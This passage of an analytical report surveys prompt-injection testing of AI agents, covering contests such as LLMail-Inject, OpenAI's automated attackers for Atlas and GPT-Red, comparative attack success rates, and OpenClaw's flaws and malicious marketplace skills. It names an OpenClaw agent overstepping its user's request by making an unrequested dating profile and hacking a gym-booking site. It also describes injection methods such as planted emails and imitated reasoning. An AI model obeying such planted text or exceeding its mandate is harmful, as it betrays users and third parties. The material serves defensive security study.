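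Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are much higher than 60,000 out of 1.8 million because a session could contain several attempts. The indirect rates are also higher than those in the later Arena, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the Arena used newer models, required concealment and allowed only one planted text.

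Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark. When they published it, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark has since replaced it because Claude models had almost stopped failing. Nearly every model failed the test in 2025, but a year later it could hardly distinguish the best models, even though new attacks still succeeded against them. One reason CAISI gives for holding contests is that strong models increasingly resist known attacks, so evaluators need people to look for new ones.

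### LLMail-Inject and a defended email assistant

Microsoft's contest came closest to testing a real email assistant with guardrails. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a simulated assistant that could search a mailbox and send email. Participants wrote an email to its user and won if the assistant retrieved the email, no detector flagged it, and the assistant then sent a specified message to a specified address. In the hardest of four levels, that message had to contain a confidential profit forecast from another email.

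The attackers couldn't see the assistant's answer, but they learned which of these steps had succeeded. They also knew in general how each defence worked, though not the assistant's exact instructions or the name of its email tool. They had a more realistic amount of knowledge than attackers in the Arena, although a stranger attacking a real mailbox would rarely get such clear feedback.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. The assistant retrieved about 362,000 of them, and 180,000 of those passed the defences undetected. Of these, 7,200 made the assistant use its email tool, and 3,000 produced the correct message, which is 0.8% of all submissions.

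Emails that a detector caught would have been more effective than those it missed, triggering the tool 19% of the time compared with 4%. Disguising an instruction well enough to get it past a detector often makes it too weak for the model to follow.

The contest used four defences, separately and together. Two of them, Spotlighting and the classifier Prompt Shields, are among Microsoft's guardrails. The third, TaskTracker, looks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads an email. The fourth was an ordinary language model asked to flag attacks.

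| Defence | Teams that beat it at the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini | Average attempts before a team's first success | Attacks caught in a later replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not given | not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 17% | not given | 99.8% for the detectors combined |

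The judge caught 99.4% of attacks in the replay, but nearly a third of the teams that tried to beat it at the hardest level succeeded. These figures are consistent because a persistent team will eventually get past a detector that misses one attack in 167.

The results also allow a rough check of how much layering defences helps. If a team's chances against each of the four defences were independent, multiplying the success rates would predict that 4% of teams beat the combination, but 17% did. The comparison is inexact because different teams attempted different levels, but it fits the evidence from EchoLeak.

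For the second phase, in March and April 2025, Microsoft improved the detectors, gave the assistant defensive instructions and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. None of the further 90,916 submissions beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. Because Microsoft made these changes together, Abdelnabi and colleagues can't tell which ones mattered. It is also uncertain how well the defences would hold up against other attackers, since only a limited number took part.

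Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the collected emails on models that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5 with extended reasoning. They also succeeded 32% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues also broke, a far higher rate than in older benchmarks. Many of the emails read like notes from a colleague asking for a small favour, whereas the older benchmarks relied on a few fixed templates.

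The contest's organisers set each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails, which could still mean two false alarms a day for someone who receives 40 emails. The judge also cost much more to run than the text classifier.

### What open contests find and what they miss

The main advantage of a contest is that it brings in people with ideas the developer would not have had. Even one such person can matter. One participant's simulation attack worked in half of the Arena's scenarios. The number of participants can therefore be misleading. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the Arena's activity, so the result depended heavily on who they were. A developer's own team might well have found the same attacks, but it couldn't have known in advance that it had found them all.

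The competition run by Nasr and colleagues awarded $200 for the shortest working attack on each challenge, and others could take the prize by finding a shorter one. This encourages short attacks, while a real attacker would care more about making an email look innocent. Anyone who knows an attack worth more than the prize also has a reason to keep it secret.

A more serious limit is that the organisers decide in advance what attackers can try to achieve. Participants in LLMail-Inject could look for new ways to make an assistant send an email, but could not discover a relay like the one through Teams in EchoLeak. A contest between models also could not reveal the flaw in how Gemini checked a user's consent. Those weaknesses were in the products around the models, and finding them required access to the products. The Arena also left out attacks that take several steps, so we can learn little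 from it about planted text that stays in an assistant's memory for weeks.

Contests also take time to organise. In earlier system cards, Anthropic reported results from a live bug bounty in which people attacked its latest model directly, but it was still setting up the bounty for Claude Opus 5 when it published that model's system card.

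## OpenAI's automated attacker and the testing of ChatGPT Atlas

A product can change several times between contests, so OpenAI has tried to search for attacks continuously by training a language model to do it. In December 2025, it described how it was using this automated attacker on ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in assistant.

### Two months from release to repair

OpenAI released Atlas on 21 October 2025. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) describes it as based on Chromium, the open-source engine behind Google's Chrome. In agent mode, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types as the user would, so it can read and send email in any mailbox the user is logged in to. The designers of Gemini and Copilot decide which tools the assistant gets and can leave out a dangerous one, but a browser agent has one very general tool that lets it do roughly whatever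 the user can do on the web, including sending money and deleting files.

At the launch, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company had done extensive red-teaming, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added overlapping guardrails. He also called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Two days later, Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, reported that users had already posted working attacks. In one, a web page changed the contents of the user's clipboard when the agent clicked a button, so a user who pasted later, even after the agent had finished its task, could end up on a phishing site. In December, Nolan wrote that other researchers had changed the agent's behaviour with a few words hidden in a Google Doc.

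These demonstrations didn't include success rates, and their general method wasn't new. Brave, which makes a competing browser, had already shown that hidden text on web pages could hijack Perplexity's browser, Comet. Willison wrote that the main defence in Atlas seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent closely, and asked OpenAI to explain what else it was doing.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 22 December, 62 days after the release, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company said its automated attacker had found a new class of attack, and that it had recently shipped a retrained model and stronger safeguards in response. OpenAI doesn't describe the class or say when the attacker found it, so users may have had a vulnerable agent for up to two months, despite the red-teaming before the launch. OpenAI says its attacker is finding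 new strategies before they appear in real attacks.

### How the attacker learns

OpenAI had worked on automated attacks before Atlas existed. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why indirect prompt injection was difficult to automate. A program searching for jailbreaks can use one grader to check for unsafe text, but the goal of an injection can be anything the user didn't want, so no single grader covers every goal.

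The attacker used on Atlas is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. Suppose the attack is meant to make the agent send an email that the user didn't ask for. While still reasoning, the attacker drafts an injection and submits it to a simulator, which runs a copy of the agent that encounters the text during a task. The simulator returns the agent's complete reasoning and actions, which might show, for example, that the agent detected the instruction but treated its source as suspect. The attacker then revises the text and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary, before producing a final version.

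The attacker learns from the agent's reasoning and actions during each attack, and training over many attacks makes it better at attacking in general. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because a harmful task can take many steps, with no sign of success until the end. Google DeepMind's automated attackers had searched for texts that triggered a single tool call, whereas OpenAI says its attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps.

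OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently work. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's standing instructions. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can add that technique to the same process.

In one example from OpenAI, the automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative and sent the user's CEO a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. There was no real victim, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* calls the example hypothetical, but OpenAI presents it as a working exploit that its attacker found.

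The attack showed that something the agent reads during a task can replace the task. Several of the guardrails in the earlier cases would have done little to stop it, because a resignation letter contains no dangerous content or stolen data, and this one went to someone the user might well write to. A confirmation request could have stopped it, and OpenAI says it designs its agents to ask before they send an email. Its account of the demonstration doesn't explain why this didn't prevent the resignation.

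### Why a continuous search could work

An outsider needs only one attack that works, but the developer has to find only the attacks that outsiders are likely to find, and find them first. It can then fix every user's agent at once, while the outsider has to start again. If this goes well, working attacks become hard to find and stop working soon after someone finds them.

OpenAI has some advantages over outside attackers. It can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, and Jain and colleagues' small control experiment suggested that feedback matters much more than the number of attempts. OpenAI also has far more computing power than most attackers, and it builds its automated attacker from its own best models, so the automated attacker should improve along with the agent. The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside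 reports. This is the best evidence in the December post, because it means the program did more than produce variants of known attacks.

OpenAI doesn't publish how many of the human testers' strategies its attacker rediscovered without help. If people had found 20 strategies and the attacker rediscovered 15 of them, we could guess that it finds about three quarters of what skilled people find. Without such a figure, we know that the attacker finds some things people miss, but not how much it misses.

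### What the December post leaves open

The attacker can only search the situations that its makers simulate, and it gets a reward only for the harms that they score. In the clipboard attack, for example, the agent does nothing visibly wrong, and the harm comes later, when the user pastes. A simulator that stops at the end of the agent's task would record the attack as a failure. OpenAI may well have added such cases, but its post doesn't describe the range of situations it simulates.

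OpenAI also doesn't report the attack success rate before or after the update. It doesn't say how many attacks its automated attacker found, what share of them the new model resists, or whether the new model is worse at ordinary tasks. We can't tell from the post whether the update made attacks slightly harder or nearly impossible.

Anthropic has published figures of this kind for its own browser agent. It gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The corresponding rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. Nobody could have learned from a list of safeguards how little the old ones protected Opus 4.5.

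Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem, which is that it's unclear what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. He doubted that the trade-off made sense for everyday users yet. The automated attacker also finds less obvious failures that human testers missed, but Eriksen is right that each repair leaves the agent with the same access as before.

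### Reducing a risk that stays

OpenAI says that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, but that finding and fixing attacks quickly can materially reduce the risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. The two differ in at least one important way, because a scammer has to deceive people who all react differently, while copies of one model react in similar ways. An attack that works on one user's agent may therefore work on thousands. This similarity also helps the defender, since OpenAI can retrain every copy of a model, which nobody can do with people.

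By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more weight on limiting the damage from attacks. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation of people. One example, reported by outside researchers in 2025, was an email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting and presented the theft of an employee's details as part of an approved process. The attack worked half the time in a test where the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss such attacks, because spotting them is like spotting a lie without knowing the background.

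OpenAI therefore treats the agent like a customer-service worker who will sometimes be deceived, and whose employer uses software to limit the refunds they can give. One limit on the agent, called Safe Url, detects when opening a web address would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI also applied Safe Url to pages that the agent opened in Atlas. Safe Url addresses the leaks seen in EchoLeak, but it would presumably not have stopped the resignation letter, which caused harm without revealing any secret.

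An update on 24 February made the agent more persistent at tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026). This persistence is useful, but each email the agent reads is another chance for a stranger to reach it. Two months earlier, OpenAI had advised users to avoid broad requests to review their email and do whatever was needed, and to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task allowed it. The test results from December came from an agent that gave up sooner and so read fewer messages.

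Atlas lasted less than ten months. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its end on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 August as the date it would stop working. OpenAI kept the browser's abilities in other products, directing users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* describes a new product, ChatGPT Work, that carries out longer tasks on the user's computer or on OpenAI's servers. The attacks and the training apply only partly to these products, because a user who is away while an agent works on a server has less chance to notice a mistake.

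### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger automated attacker of the same name. GPT-Red learned by playing against a group of defending models that trained at the same time. It earned a reward for each valid attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could learn to be safe by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on some of its largest training runs of this type, and it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

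OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, using scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human participants found one in 13%. Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite, with human participants doing better than their automated search. Such comparisons depend heavily on how many attempts each side gets, which OpenAI doesn't report, but the number of attempts alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

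GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. It first practised on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order. This shows that attacks found in simulation can work outside it, and is better evidence of that than the resignation letter. But an outsider with a good enough copy of a product could practise attacks in the same way.

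An early version of GPT-Red found that text imitating a model's own reasoning could succeed against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI says such attacks now succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The same strategy was also the most successful in the Arena, so in this case the automated search and the human participants found the same weakness.

### Do the repairs work against other attackers?

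OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the training worked very well in OpenAI's own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user is the attacker. Indirect injections, which matter more for email, succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the other two versions.

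A model can evidently become much better at resisting one attacker without becoming much better at resisting others. On Gray Swan's benchmark of human-written attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic's figures, which Schneier quotes, show attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 with earlier, weaker versions of GPT-Red, so part of the gain may have come before. OpenAI's indirect tests and Gray Swan's benchmark also rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders, with Sol the easiest to attack in the former and the hardest in the latter.

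The next model improved on both tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the model before it. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about three. The first test counts single attempts, but this difference explains little of the gap, since converting the Gray Swan figures to single attempts, assuming attempts are independent, gives a factor of only 3.5.

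The smaller factor is probably the better guide to how a new attacker would fare, because Astra's training used GPT-Red's approach and the internal test used the same family of attackers. OpenAI used an attacker excluded from training to write half of the prompts in its jailbreak tests, but it describes no such separation for the injection tests. Even the factor of three may be too high if OpenAI trained on Gray Swan's contest data.

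### Which published rates can be compared

Developers now publish much more than OpenAI did in December 2025. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* points out that as late as April 2026, the system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connected services. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models pass almost all of it. The published figures still come from different attackers, products and ways of counting, and Google's account of Workspace gives no rate.

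| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test, adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attacks without safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | After one attempt, 17.8% without safeguards; after 200, 78.6% without and 57.1% with |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's later browser test, 129 environments | 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, 0.5% with |
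| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 collected attacks | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, the same 1,130 attacks | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 collected attacks | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan, the same 1,810 attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 3.77% of attempts |
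| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 0.21% of attempts |

The safest comparisons are between models that one developer tested in the same way and reported together. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against GPT-5.6 Sol in one system card, and about a third as often against Astra as against Sol in another. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable because the two cards used different sets of attacks, and Sol's own rate differs by seven percentage points between them. Opus 5 is probably more resistant than Astra, given its lower rate relative to Sol, but that is only a guess until someone tests both on the same attacks with the same safeguards.

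Comparisons over time within one company can also mislead. In Anthropic's browser test, Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.0% without safeguards, and the later Opus 4.8 had 31.5%. The test probably became harder, rather than the models becoming easier to attack, because newer models mostly did better than older ones within the later test, where Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7%.

The effect of safeguards also depends on what the agent is doing. In the browser, they stopped nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8. But VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, safeguards reduced the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed only from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. A single attack success rate for a model is therefore of little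 use for judging whether it can safely handle someone's email.

The most impressive figure is the zero for Opus 5, which prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 4.8 with safeguards was already at 0.5%, so Anthropic's products had little room to improve. By the rule of three, a result of zero in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a weakness in about 2% of similar scenarios, and it is weaker evidence about scenarios of a different kind.

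### Testing an agent that never stops

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, uses the user's connected tools and follows up by email, text message and Slack. This time OpenAI published attack results the same day, in an addition to Astra's system card.

An internal version of GPT-Red wrote emails meant to make a dot reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. It had details of the dot's task, tools and rules for when to ask the user. In the first test, each of 100 simulated runs delivered 500 emails, including 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the second test, GPT-Red refined one email at a time using the dot's responses and tool calls, and failed in all 2,638 attempts.

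If all the attack emails were independent, the first result would put the success rate below about 0.02%. But emails within one run share a user, a setting and an attacker, so counting the 100 runs instead is more cautious. On that basis, up to 3% of such mailboxes could contain a successful attack. This is still a much stronger result than anything OpenAI published about Atlas.

Human testers tried attacks involving email, calendars, shopping and business tasks, often impersonating colleagues or online services. Most of their attacks failed too, including every attempt to add outsiders to internal meetings. But they found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in when dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI tightened the rules and retested some of the scenarios. The card doesn't specify whether GPT-Red's tests came before or after these changes, so its clean results may be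 partly due to fixes for problems the human testers had already found.

Some known weaknesses remained at launch. OpenAI judged them acceptable because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, were often hard to reproduce, and depended either on advanced techniques across several services or on a user who had given the dot very broad permission. An automated test confined to a mailbox would not find an attack that works across several services. Broad permission may also be more common with dots than it was with Atlas, since people will use an agent that runs all day so that they don't have to approve each step.

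## OpenClaw: the first months of an open-source personal agent

OpenAI could test dots as a whole because it supplied the model, the software and the computers they run on. No single company supplies all of these for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in November 2025. It has also been called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Users install it on their own machines, connect it to a language model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and give it access to their email, calendars, messaging apps or smart-home devices. They send it commands through an app such as WhatsApp or Signal. Add-ons called skills, which contain instructions and sometimes code, let it do new tasks. Outside developers publish them on a marketplace called ClawHub.

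### How fast it spread, and how fast anyone tested it

| Date | Days since the first code | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | 0 | Steinberger records the first code, under the name Warelay |
| 19 December 2025 | 25 | The project first describes itself as a personal AI assistant |
| Last week of January 2026 | 62–68 | Installations rise from 1,000 to more than 21,000 |
| 30 January 2026 | 67 | A new version repairs the first serious vulnerability |
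| 3 February 2026 | 71 | The press reports 341 malicious skills |
| 9 February 2026 | 77 | The press reports that ClawHub now scans skills |
| February 2026 | 69–96 | One of the first academic security evaluations appears |
| April 2026 | 128–157 | Researchers publish tests of six agents of this type |

Willison (2026) took the first two dates from the project's version history. The installation figures come second-hand from CyberInsider and probably cover only machines that an internet scan could find. Another common measure is stars on GitHub, which hosts the code. OpenClaw reached 196,000 stars in under three months, according to Willison, but a star is closer to a bookmark than to an installation.

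OpenClaw's first serious repair came 67 days after its first code, similar to the 62 days between Atlas's release and OpenAI's account of its retraining. But if CyberInsider's figures are roughly right, most of OpenClaw's early users arrived in the last week before the repair, so a typical user ran the vulnerable software for days rather than months.

The same growth made it very difficult to test the software in time. A two-week evaluation that began at 1,000 installations would have ended after the number had passed 21,000. The software would also have changed in the meantime. Willison counted 10,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 600 contributors in under three months, or more than 110 a day.

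The developers were still setting up a security programme at this point. In the February post announcing skill scanning, OpenClaw promised that "in the coming days" it would publish a threat model, details of an audit of all its code and a formal process for reporting flaws.

### Flaws in the software

The vulnerability repaired on 30 January, CVE-2026-25253, had a severity of 8.8 out of 10. According to Steinberger's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News, OpenClaw's control page trusted a server address without checking where it came from. A malicious link could therefore make the page send the user's access token to an attacker. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) shows that one visit to a malicious website was enough for an attacker to take over the assistant and the computer, even if the assistant wasn't reachable from the internet.

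The model didn't have to read any hostile text, so no classifier or training against injections would have helped. The stolen token also let the attacker switch off the confirmation requests and the isolated environment for running commands. Both guardrails contain a misbehaving model, but only as long as nobody else can change their settings.

The security company depthfirst found the flaw by running its scanner on the public code, and someone else reported it independently. An ordinary code review before release might well have found it too, though depthfirst sells such reviews. The developers fixed it quickly, and OpenClaw now asks the user to confirm a new server address. Microsoft and Google repaired Copilot and Gemini on their own servers, but each OpenClaw user had to install the update and replace any token that might have leaked.

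Other weaknesses came from how people set up the software. Resecurity found hundreds of installations exposed on the public internet, many with weak authentication or unsafe settings. In several cases an outsider could have read private chats or run commands on the machine. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* reports that OpenClaw stored passwords and access keys as plain text, and that some remained in backups after the user deleted them. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, still didn't encrypt its store of secrets.

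### Criminals in the marketplace

Real attackers were active on ClawHub, whereas the attacks on Gemini and Copilot were demonstrations by researchers. The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign. Underhill (2026) reported the discovery on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*.

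Most of the malicious skills had professional-looking documentation that included instructions to first install another program, which was malware that could steal passwords and other private data. Seventeen of the skills were advertised as connecting the assistant to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services. The attack relied on users assuming that a skill on the project's own marketplace was safe.

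By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. That was more than double its earlier count, but the share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. None of these figures measures how many people installed a malicious skill, which matters more.

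Whether these attacks count as prompt injection is debatable. If a person reads the documentation and installs the malware, that is ordinary fraud, and the model's resistance to injections is irrelevant. If the assistant reads the same text and runs the installer itself, it has obeyed a stranger's instructions. Koi doesn't report how often each happened.

ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a malware-detection service, within about a week of the first reports (Underhill covered the change on 9 February). The service compares each skill with known malware, and a language model describes what the skill's code does. ClawHub blocks skills labelled malicious, adds a warning to suspicious ones and rescans all skills daily. In its announcement, OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and said it would miss carefully written injections. An attacker could also try to influence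 the language model's verdict, because the model has to read text the attacker wrote.

### Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

Only attacks through outside content directly test the guardrails against injection. The first academic evaluations include such attacks but mix them with others. In February, *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026) introduced a test of the complete agent that covers the user's requests, outside content, tool calls and memory. It found critical weaknesses at several of these stages, and attacks could spread from one stage to the next and build up over a long interaction. In April, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran 205 tests on six agents with several models. Its 13 categories follow the stages of a break-in, from gathering information to stealing data and disrupting a business, so its results don't isolate resistance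 to attacks through outside content.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit that scored OpenClaw's robustness to prompt injection at only 57%, which presumably means that 43% of the attacks worked. The OpenClaw assistant in the open challenge Willison described did far better, but it ran on one particular model with extra written rules and faced attackers with only one kind of goal. OpenClaw's attack success rate therefore varies with the setup and the type of attack.

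Software flaws can also open new routes for injections. GitLab's February advisory *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) describes how strangers who could reach an installation could write text of their choice into its logs. The designers had treated the logs as a safe place for outside text, which does little harm while only people read them. But users now also ask language models to read the logs and find out what went wrong, which puts that text into the model's context.

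*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) argues that OpenClaw's security problems reflect a repeated failure to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart, rather than isolated bugs. It draws on 162 relevant Reddit posts and 180 reports from the project's GitHub page. The log flaw and the stolen token both fit this explanation. Programmers could repair the token flaw by adding a check, but nobody has an equally reliable check for a persuasive email. The sample consists of problems that users noticed and reported, so it may miss successful injections.

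### How the developers classify injections

A May 2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation assumes one trusted user per installation. OpenClaw's settings can restrict who may give the assistant orders, but by default, quoted messages and earlier conversation from people who aren't on the approved list still enter the assistant's context.

The documentation also lists the kinds of reports that the developers usually close without action, including reports of prompt injections that don't also bypass a login, a policy or the isolated environment. The September 2026 documentation still had this rule. The rule is defensible because anyone can produce another wording that fools a model, and a small project could receive more such reports than it can handle.

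The rule becomes a problem when combined with the default settings. According to the May documentation, the assistant can run commands on the user's computer without asking for confirmation unless the user changes this setting, and the developers call this default intentional. (In February, depthfirst had described confirmation requests for dangerous commands as the default, so either the default changed or the two accounts differ.) An email that gets the model to run a harmful command therefore bypasses no barrier, so a report about it could be closed without action. Microsoft, by contrast, gave EchoLeak a vulnerability number. The number of published vulnerabilities is therefore a poor way to compare OpenClaw's resistance to injections with Copilot's.

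### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm when nobody has attacked it. In February 2026, Jack Luo, a computer science student, said his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and begun screening matches. He had told it to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents, but hadn't explicitly asked for a dating profile. In August, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that was hacking an Australian gym-booking website, apparently to move its user up a queue.

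A perfect filter for injections would not prevent either case, because the agent was pursuing its user's request by means the user hadn't chosen. Confirmation requests and limits on tools could help, as they do against injections. In practice the causes can be hard to separate, because an agent that explores a site full of other agents' posts may act on something it read there, and its user may never find out.

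### Who could have tested the whole?

Each party could test part of the system. A company such as Anthropic can test how its model responds to hostile emails, but doesn't control what OpenClaw lets the model do afterwards. OpenClaw's developers know their software, but not which model, skills and accounts a user will combine with it. A skill's author may be the attacker. Only the user knows the full combination, and most users have neither the time nor the expertise to test it.

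Testing every combination was impossible, since 2,857 skills make about 4.1 million pairs even before anyone chooses a model or sets permissions. But the common combinations should have been tested. The developers, or a model company that saw its model becoming popular for this purpose, could have connected the default installation to a test mailbox, run it on a few of the most-used models, and attacked it. The April evaluation shows that outsiders can test several agents and models together, but *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) found in May that most studies still looked at particular attacks or isolated components.

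Such a test would have been most useful before the last week of January, but few people had a reason to run one then. The developers of a hobby project can't know that it will have tens of thousands of users the next week. One solution is to make the safest settings the default, so that early users depend less on tests nobody has done yet. The May documentation contains a restrictive configuration of this kind, but it turns off commands, file access and automation, which are much of the reason people install OpenClaw.

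### The case for releasing it this way

The developers' best argument is that OpenClaw's code is open. Outsiders could inspect it without permission, and several did within weeks, whereas Aim's researchers first had to work out how Copilot works. Attackers can read the code too, but two independent researchers reported the stolen-token flaw, and a fix was out before depthfirst published the details.

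OpenClaw's documentation warns that no setup is "perfectly secure" and advises users to start with the least access that works. One maintainer said the project is too dangerous for anyone who can't run a command line. Many users think adults who understand the risk have the right to take it with their own accounts.

That argument is weaker where other people bear the risk. A mailbox contains other people's confidential messages, and the gym had not agreed to anything. An employee who connects a work account puts the employer at risk, and in March 2026 China restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. The warnings are also better suited to a small group of programmers than to a wide audience. Version 2.0 made installation easier but still didn't turn on the isolated environment by default.

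### What the law required

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the law that deals most directly with testing products like OpenClaw. It covers software and connected devices placed on the EU market, but under the dates adopted in 2024, its duties start too late to have applied during OpenClaw's first months. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, giving a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also test their products' security regularly, ship them with secure default settings and take due care with third-party components.

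The Act exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exemption probably covers Steinberger's original project. It also creates the category of "open-source software steward" for organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they have fewer duties than manufacturers and don't face fines under the Act. The OpenClaw Foundation may qualify as a steward. Steinberger announced its creation on 14 February 2026, when he said he was joining OpenAI.

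A company that sells its own OpenClaw-based product in the EU would normally count as a manufacturer, so from December 2027 it would be responsible for testing the whole product, including the open-source parts. Someone who downloads OpenClaw for free and chooses their own model and skills would still have no manufacturer responsible for testing the combination.

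## Hidden instructions found in real emails and web pages

In 2026, security companies and academic researchers found malicious add-ons as well as instructions for AI systems hidden in ordinary emails and web pages. They have documented thousands of attempts, but no confirmed loss caused by a connected assistant obeying such instructions.

### Phishing emails for two readers

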